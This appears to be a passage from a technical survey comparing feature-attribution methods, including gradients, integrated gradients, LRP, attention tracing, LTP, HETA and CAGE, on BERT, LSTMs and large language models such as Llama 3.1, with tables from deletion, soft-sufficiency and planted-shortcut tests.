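*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* makes this objection precise by identifying the kind of change that each method approximates best. The gradient best approximates the effect of random noise that shrinks towards zero, occlusion that of removing one feature, and integrated gradients that of scaling the whole input down towards zero. The paper concludes that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying the changes of interest. Deleting a word is a large change, so a deletion test uses the gradient well outside the range where it should be accurate.

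A test could be made to favor the squared gradient by shifting each word's vector the same tiny distance in the direction that changes the output most, then measuring that change. For small enough shifts, the squared gradient would rank the words correctly by the definition of a derivative, so the test would only confirm that definition. LRP would often do worse. In Model A, all the words would tie, as their squared gradients do, but LRP would still rank "good" above "film".

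Researchers have used gradients to explain predictions, as Li and colleagues did with their heat maps. When the scores are used this way, it is fair to test whether high-scoring words support the prediction. The experiments give good reason not to use squared gradients to explain predictions, especially in recurrent networks, but they do not show that squared gradients measure sensitivity badly.

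## Tests on transformers and large language models

A transformer mixes information from different words in every layer, and a language model produces a sequence of tokens instead of one class. Both make it harder to attribute an output to input embeddings and require researchers to make more choices before testing a method.

### From the embedding to the next token

In the first transformer block, attention adds information about neighbouring words to the vector at the position of "film", and later blocks add more. A score for this position in a middle layer therefore reflects those words as well as "film". To score individual words, a method has to trace the output back to the embeddings.

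A language model predicts the next token from its final vector at the last position. Jantsch and colleagues point out that only the last word's embedding x contributes directly to this vector. It directly adds x·t to the score of a token with unembedding vector t. Every other word affects the prediction only through attention. In Model A, by contrast, every word's contribution is entirely direct.

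When a word is removed from a transformer's input, the other positions lose that word's content, and the model redistributes its attention among the remaining words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* separates these two effects by testing attribution methods both with attention recomputed for the altered text and with the attention weights from the original text. Its main results use recomputed attention.

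### Choosing a target

The simplest target is the score of one next token. Jantsch and colleagues use the score before the softmax, while Pramanik and colleagues use the log-probability of the token. For a token v, the gradient of the log-probability is

∇log p_v = ∇f_v − Σ_u p_u ∇f_u,

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability therefore compares the token with a weighted average of all tokens. When the model is almost certain of v, the two terms nearly cancel and the gradient vanishes. Vanishing gradients are one reason to stop at the score before the softmax, as Jantsch and colleagues do. The cost is that they miss anything that helps the right token only by suppressing its competitors.

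For an answer of several tokens, *ABLE* adds up the log-probabilities:

S = Σ_j log P(o_j | question, o_1, …, o_{j−1}).

It does this for every option of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, so each word of a question gets one score per option, including options the model would reject. Shilpika and colleagues explain the probability of a whole free-form response. When the model samples its responses at random, they run the prompt 500 times and choose the most frequent response. They then keep that response's tokens fixed while they vary the prompt, because otherwise the scores of different words could refer to different responses.

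Attribution methods can also explain the difference between the scores of two answers. Suppose a prompt contains the word "slow" and ends with "Sentiment:", and the model can continue with "positive" or "negative". "Sentiment" might add 4 to the scores of both continuations, while "slow" adds 0.5 to "negative" and takes 0.5 from "positive". If we explain the score of "negative", "Sentiment" gets 4 and "slow" gets 0.5. If we explain the score of "negative" minus the score of "positive", "Sentiment" gets 0 and "slow" gets 1, which is more useful to someone asking why the model chose "negative".

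When two candidates compete for the same next token, the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their scores before the softmax, because both log-probabilities subtract the same normalising term. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are linear in the target, so we can either attribute this difference directly or compute attributions for each candidate and subtract them. This doesn't work for gradient norms, where we have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. The result always depends on the alternative chosen, and Pramanik et al. criticise TDD, a method that compares a target token with an alternative, for being highly sensitive to this choice.

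The simplest way to combine a prompt word's gradient-times-input scores over generation steps is to add up its scores for each token of the answer. Because differentiation is linear, this gives the same result as computing the word's score for the summed log-probability, provided the gradients are taken only with respect to the prompt.

### Tests on BERT

Atanasova and colleagues compared methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT in 2020. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, to classify film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and to classify tweets. People had highlighted the important words in all three datasets. The researchers averaged five measures:

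- agreement with the human highlighting
- the loss of performance as they masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, highest scores first
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether models with similar internal activations give similar scores for the same text
- whether texts with similar activations get similar scores from the same model

The table gives these averages, using L2 norms for the gradient methods.

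| Method | BERT, sentence pairs | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | LSTM, sentence pairs | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
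| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The gradient norm did about as well on BERT as on the LSTM, and usually better than occlusion. In the hybrid-document tests by Poerner's group, by contrast, it came near the bottom. However, only the masking test directly measures what the model used, and random scores beat occlusion on film reviews with BERT, so the average is a poor guide to faithfulness. Atanasova and her co-authors report that gradient methods also did best on the masking test alone, but that test masks the highest-scoring words first, which makes the lack of a sign less of a disadvantage.

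#### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* begins with a BERT classifier's prediction for a film review. Gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected the model of relying on names couldn't tell which to believe. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted evidence:

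1. Invent tokens that occur in none of the original texts.
2. Copy some training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels by a rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right nearly every time and the second should do no better than chance.
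5. Score the words of these texts, and count how many of the k planted tokens are among the k highest-scoring.

The researchers used three rules to label texts. In the first, a single special token decides the label. In the second, the token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. For the two-token rules, the researchers also added single special tokens to some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone would not be reliable evidence of the label.

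The models trained on planted tokens labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, and the other models labelled 50% correctly. This confirms that only the planted tokens determined the predictions on these texts. The table shows the share of planted tokens found, averaged over datasets of film-review sentences, full film reviews and possibly toxic comments.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
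|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 77% | 52% | 99% | 97% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 73% | 43% | 44% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 82% | 80% | 58% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 100% | 78% | 99% | 75% |

(The baseline for integrated gradients is the zero vector for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.)

Gradient norms were the best of these methods on BERT and, apart from any signed average of the gradient, the weakest on the LSTM. On the LSTM, they typically ranked one of the two planted tokens high and the other much lower. In the toxic comments, both tokens appeared within the top 13 or 26 words for the LSTM, depending on the rule, compared with the top two for BERT.

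The paper suggests that residual connections, which carry each block's input past the block unchanged, make BERT's gradients less noisy, but it did not test this. The task also suits a score without a sign, because the planted tokens decide the label regardless of the other words.

Layer normalisation may explain why gradient times input did so badly on BERT. BERT normalises the sum z of its word, position and segment vectors (e, p and s), so the dot product of z with the gradient g is almost zero:

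g·z = g·e + g·p + g·s ≈ 0.

If we treat z as the input, every word scores about 0, however important it is. If we use e alone, the word's score is roughly the negative of the combined score of its position and segment vectors. Neither score is very informative about the word. The gradient's length avoids this problem because it also reflects the directions that affect the output.

By the same argument, integrated gradients with a zero baseline should fail in the same way. If we shrink every z by a factor α, the output stays the same and every gradient grows by a factor of 1/α, so the ranking of the words does not change. In the shortcut tests on BERT, this version of integrated gradients found exactly the same share of planted tokens as gradient times input on all nine datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Using the mask token as the baseline raised the share on most of the datasets.

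#### Four methods on sentiment models

Wu and Ong trained BERT on film-review sentences, tweets, full film reviews and restaurant reviews. They then deleted words from correctly classified texts, starting with the words each attribution method scored highest. Accuracy fell at similar rates on all four datasets when they ranked words by gradient norm, gradient times input or LRP. Attention tracing, which follows attention weights back through the layers and ignores all other connections, did little better than random deletion.

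The first two methods gave similar results partly because Wu and Ong used the L2 norm for both, which prevents the cancellation described above.

They also retrained each model from a different random start and correlated the word scores of the two versions.

| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient times input | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
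| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Full film reviews | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Attention tracing was almost as stable as the other methods even though it barely worked in the deletion test. A method can give the same wrong scores every time, so stability is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Hard tests on Llama

Most tests on large language models are still deletion tests. They are called "hard" when each token is either fully kept or fully removed. Jantsch and colleagues tested Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), their variant of relevance propagation, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

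1. Score the tokens of the prompt, with the correct next token as the target.
2. Replace the embeddings of the K highest-scoring tokens with zeros and record the probability of the correct next token. It should fall. This is "disruption", similar to comprehensiveness.
3. Replace all the other tokens instead and keep these K. The probability should stay high. This is "recovery", similar to what other papers call sufficiency.
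4. Repeat for different values of K and compute the area under each curve.
5. Subtract the disruption area from the recovery area.

The test used sentences that end in a fact, questions about a paragraph, and film reviews. For the last two, the researchers removed tokens only from the paragraph or review and left the instructions intact.

| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
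| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean of layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

(Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and DePass splits the internal vectors into contributions on a forward pass.)

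The gradient's results were close to random, although gradient norms had found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT. Signed pooling may be one reason, since it also ruined the gradient's results on BERT. The tasks also differ, in that a fact or an answer rarely depends on one or two tokens as completely as a planted shortcut does.

Redundancy in the film reviews weakens the deletion test. With random scores, the area was 84 for disruption and 86 for recovery, so the model usually recognised the sentiment from the remaining words. Most methods can then differ only slightly from chance, which makes LTP's lead on this task impressive. However, the comparison omits AttnLRP, which divides relevance in attention as LTP does by default, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to LTP.

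### Soft tests and the number of words kept

A hard test uses only the ranking of the words and can leave very unnatural inputs. Zhao and Shan adapted a "soft" test to language models, in which a word's score sets the chance of keeping it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes the procedure:

1. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
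2. Keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score s_i. Otherwise, replace it with zeros.
3. Run the model and measure how far its distribution over next tokens has moved from the original one. Call this distance D. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.
4. Replace all the embeddings with zeros and measure the distance again. Call it D₀.
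5. Compute soft sufficiency, Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D)/D₀. It is high if the kept words preserve the prediction.
6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities reversed, so that each token is kept with probability 1 − s_i. The new distance divided by D₀ is soft comprehensiveness, Soft-NC. It is high if removing the important words changes the prediction.

Both measures are flawed because a method can do well on them just by giving high scores. Suppose a method gives every word a score of 1, which doesn't show which words matter. The sufficiency test then keeps the whole text, so D is 0 and Soft-NS is 1, the highest possible value. The comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so Soft-NC is also 1.

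Two methods that rank words in the same order can also get different results. If one gives the words in "good film dull" scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives the squares of these scores, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.25, the sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.5 words for the first method and 1.07 for the second.

The paper solves this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. With π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, and both then have the same scores. The paper varies π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. The table shows the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions of Soft-NS have different scales, so only the order of the methods can be compared between them.

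| Method | Average words kept | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second in the original test because they kept the most words, but ranked last after the correction. Last-layer attention and value zeroing, which sets one token's internal vectors to zero at a time, moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

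No method clearly leads on sufficiency when results from the corrected test are averaged over five datasets. On Llama, six of the eight methods score between 0.493 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, has the highest average comprehensiveness on both Llama and Mistral, another open-weight model. Its lead on Llama, however, comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 on Llama, behind value zeroing (0.568), last-layer attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552).

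The correction still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the altered inputs remain unnatural. In the paper's example curves, most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5, meaning the sufficiency test keeps more than half the words. The test can't show whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

#### Results that rely on the uncorrected test

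Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected soft test to evaluate HETA, which combines attention, second derivatives and masking. The table gives some of their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with Soft-NC before Soft-NS. LongRA tests whether a model connects related words across distracting sentences, TellMeWhy contains questions about characters' motives, and WikiBio contains biographies for the model to continue.

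| Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 1.15 |
| Attention rollout | −1.48 / 0.01 | −1.48 / 0.01 | −1.48 / 0.61 |
| ContextCite | 1.17 / 0.58 | 1.20 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.57 |
| ReAGent | 1.55 / 0.36 | 1.28 / 0.34 | 1.15 / 0.38 |
| HETA | 9.9 / 2.60 | 8.6 / 2.25 | 3.70 / 2.10 |

(ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the text. ReAGent replaces tokens with alternatives suggested by another language model.)

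HETA's lead is very large, but some of the reported values are impossible under the formulas above, by which Soft-NS cannot exceed 1 and Soft-NC cannot be negative. Either the paper uses a different scale or some of the figures are wrong. Even on a valid scale, we would need to know how many words each method kept before treating a higher value as a sign of better attribution scores.

The paper's other main test has a similar problem. It joins a story passage to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracts the share of attribution on the story from the share on the evidence. The result should lie between −1 and 1, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10.

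Shilpika and colleagues compared their probabilistic method with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a normalised deletion curve and infidelity, which is the squared error when the scores are used to predict the effect of random changes to the prompt. They report that their method did better than the others or came close in most cases. The test covered six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, but only seven prompts. The deletion test may favour their method, because the test replaces tokens with others and the method averages over similar replacements.

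### Chains of reasoning

When a model reasons in several steps, adding up scores over an answer's tokens can miss facts in the prompt that the answer depends on. Suppose a prompt says that Ana has three apples, that she buys four more, and that each is worth two dollars. The model first writes that she has seven apples, then that they are worth 14 dollars. The final sentence may depend on the first two facts only through the "seven", so if we score only the prompt's direct influence on that sentence, we can miss both facts.

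*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a method called CAGE to pass this influence back through the intermediate steps:

1. Use any attribution method to score every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the model's own text, for its influence on each generated sentence.
2. Replace negative scores with 0 and divide the rest by their total, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.
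3. For the sentence to be explained, pass the share of each earlier generated sentence back to the sentences that influenced it, until only prompt sentences have a share.

If A is the table of normalised influences, with rows of zeros for the prompt, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

A covers direct influence, A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

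In the example, suppose the first two facts each have an influence of 0.5 on "seven apples", and the final sentence depends 0.6 on "seven apples", 0.1 on the first fact and 0.3 on the price. The direct scores for the three facts are then 0.1, 0 and 0.3. CAGE gives the first fact 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, the second 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0, and the price 0.3.

The paper tests this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. "Coverage" is the share of relevant sentences whose score lies within 50% of an equal split. The deletion test removes prompt sentences in order of their scores and measures the area under the probability curve; a smaller area is better. These are the results for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters.

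| Underlying method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Removing sentences, change in distribution | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Removing sentences, change in log-probability | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

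CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models. It also improved all 80 deletion results reported for arithmetic, long questions and a fact-copying task, although many of the gains were small. Because CAGE helped with five underlying methods, the improvement probably comes from including the intermediate steps.

The normalisation has drawbacks, however. It gives a score of 0 to any sentence that made the output less likely, and it always assigns all the credit to the prompt, even if a step came from the model's own knowledge. The paper reports that allowing negative influences or dropping the normalisation made the results substantially worse. The coverage measure also assumes that every relevant sentence should get about the same score, but the model may not have relied on them equally.

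### Which rankings carry over

Two of the studies tested the same version of Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews from the same collection, so we can compare their results. The table also includes the corrected soft tests for Mistral 7B. Higher is better in every column, but the columns use different scales.

| Method | Llama, hard test | Llama, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral, Soft-NS | Mistral, Soft-NC |
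|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 11.9 | 0.603 | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.1 | 0.585 | 0.410 | 0.463 | 0.442 |
| Gradient times input | 1.7 | 0.570 | 0.402 | 0.484 | 0.496 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.489 |
| Random scores | 1.5 | 0.551 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.420 |

The four methods have the same order in all three Llama columns, so changing the metric did not change the ranking. The ranking was different on Mistral, where integrated gradients came last of the four in both tests. It also changed with the task. On BoolQ, the corrected Soft-NS values for Llama put the four in exactly the reverse order, from 0.384 for the gradient to 0.337 for attention.

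ReAGent's rank depends heavily on the test. In HETA's results for Llama 70B, it has the second-highest Soft-NC on all three datasets. In the corrected test on Llama 8B, it has the lowest Soft-NC on TellMeWhy and WikiBio, below random scores. The models differ in size, so the correction may not be the only cause of the difference in rank.

The CAGE results also change with the metric. On Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients had the best coverage, but both methods that remove sentences beat it in the deletion test. That test also removes sentences, which may explain the two methods' advantage. On Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients had a coverage of 0.16 before CAGE, far below its 0.58 on Qwen.

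With a mask baseline, integrated gradients did at least as well as signed gradient times input in all nine planted-shortcut tests on BERT. Integrated gradients also did at least as well in all three hard tests on Llama. Following attention weights through many layers works poorly in hard tests. It performed about as well as random deletion in Wu and Ong's experiments, and worse than using the last layer alone on all three tasks in Jantsch and colleagues' tests.

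LTP, HETA and Grad-ELLM each score best on at least one main measure in the paper that introduced it. None of these papers compares its method with either of the other two, so how the three rank against each other is unknown.
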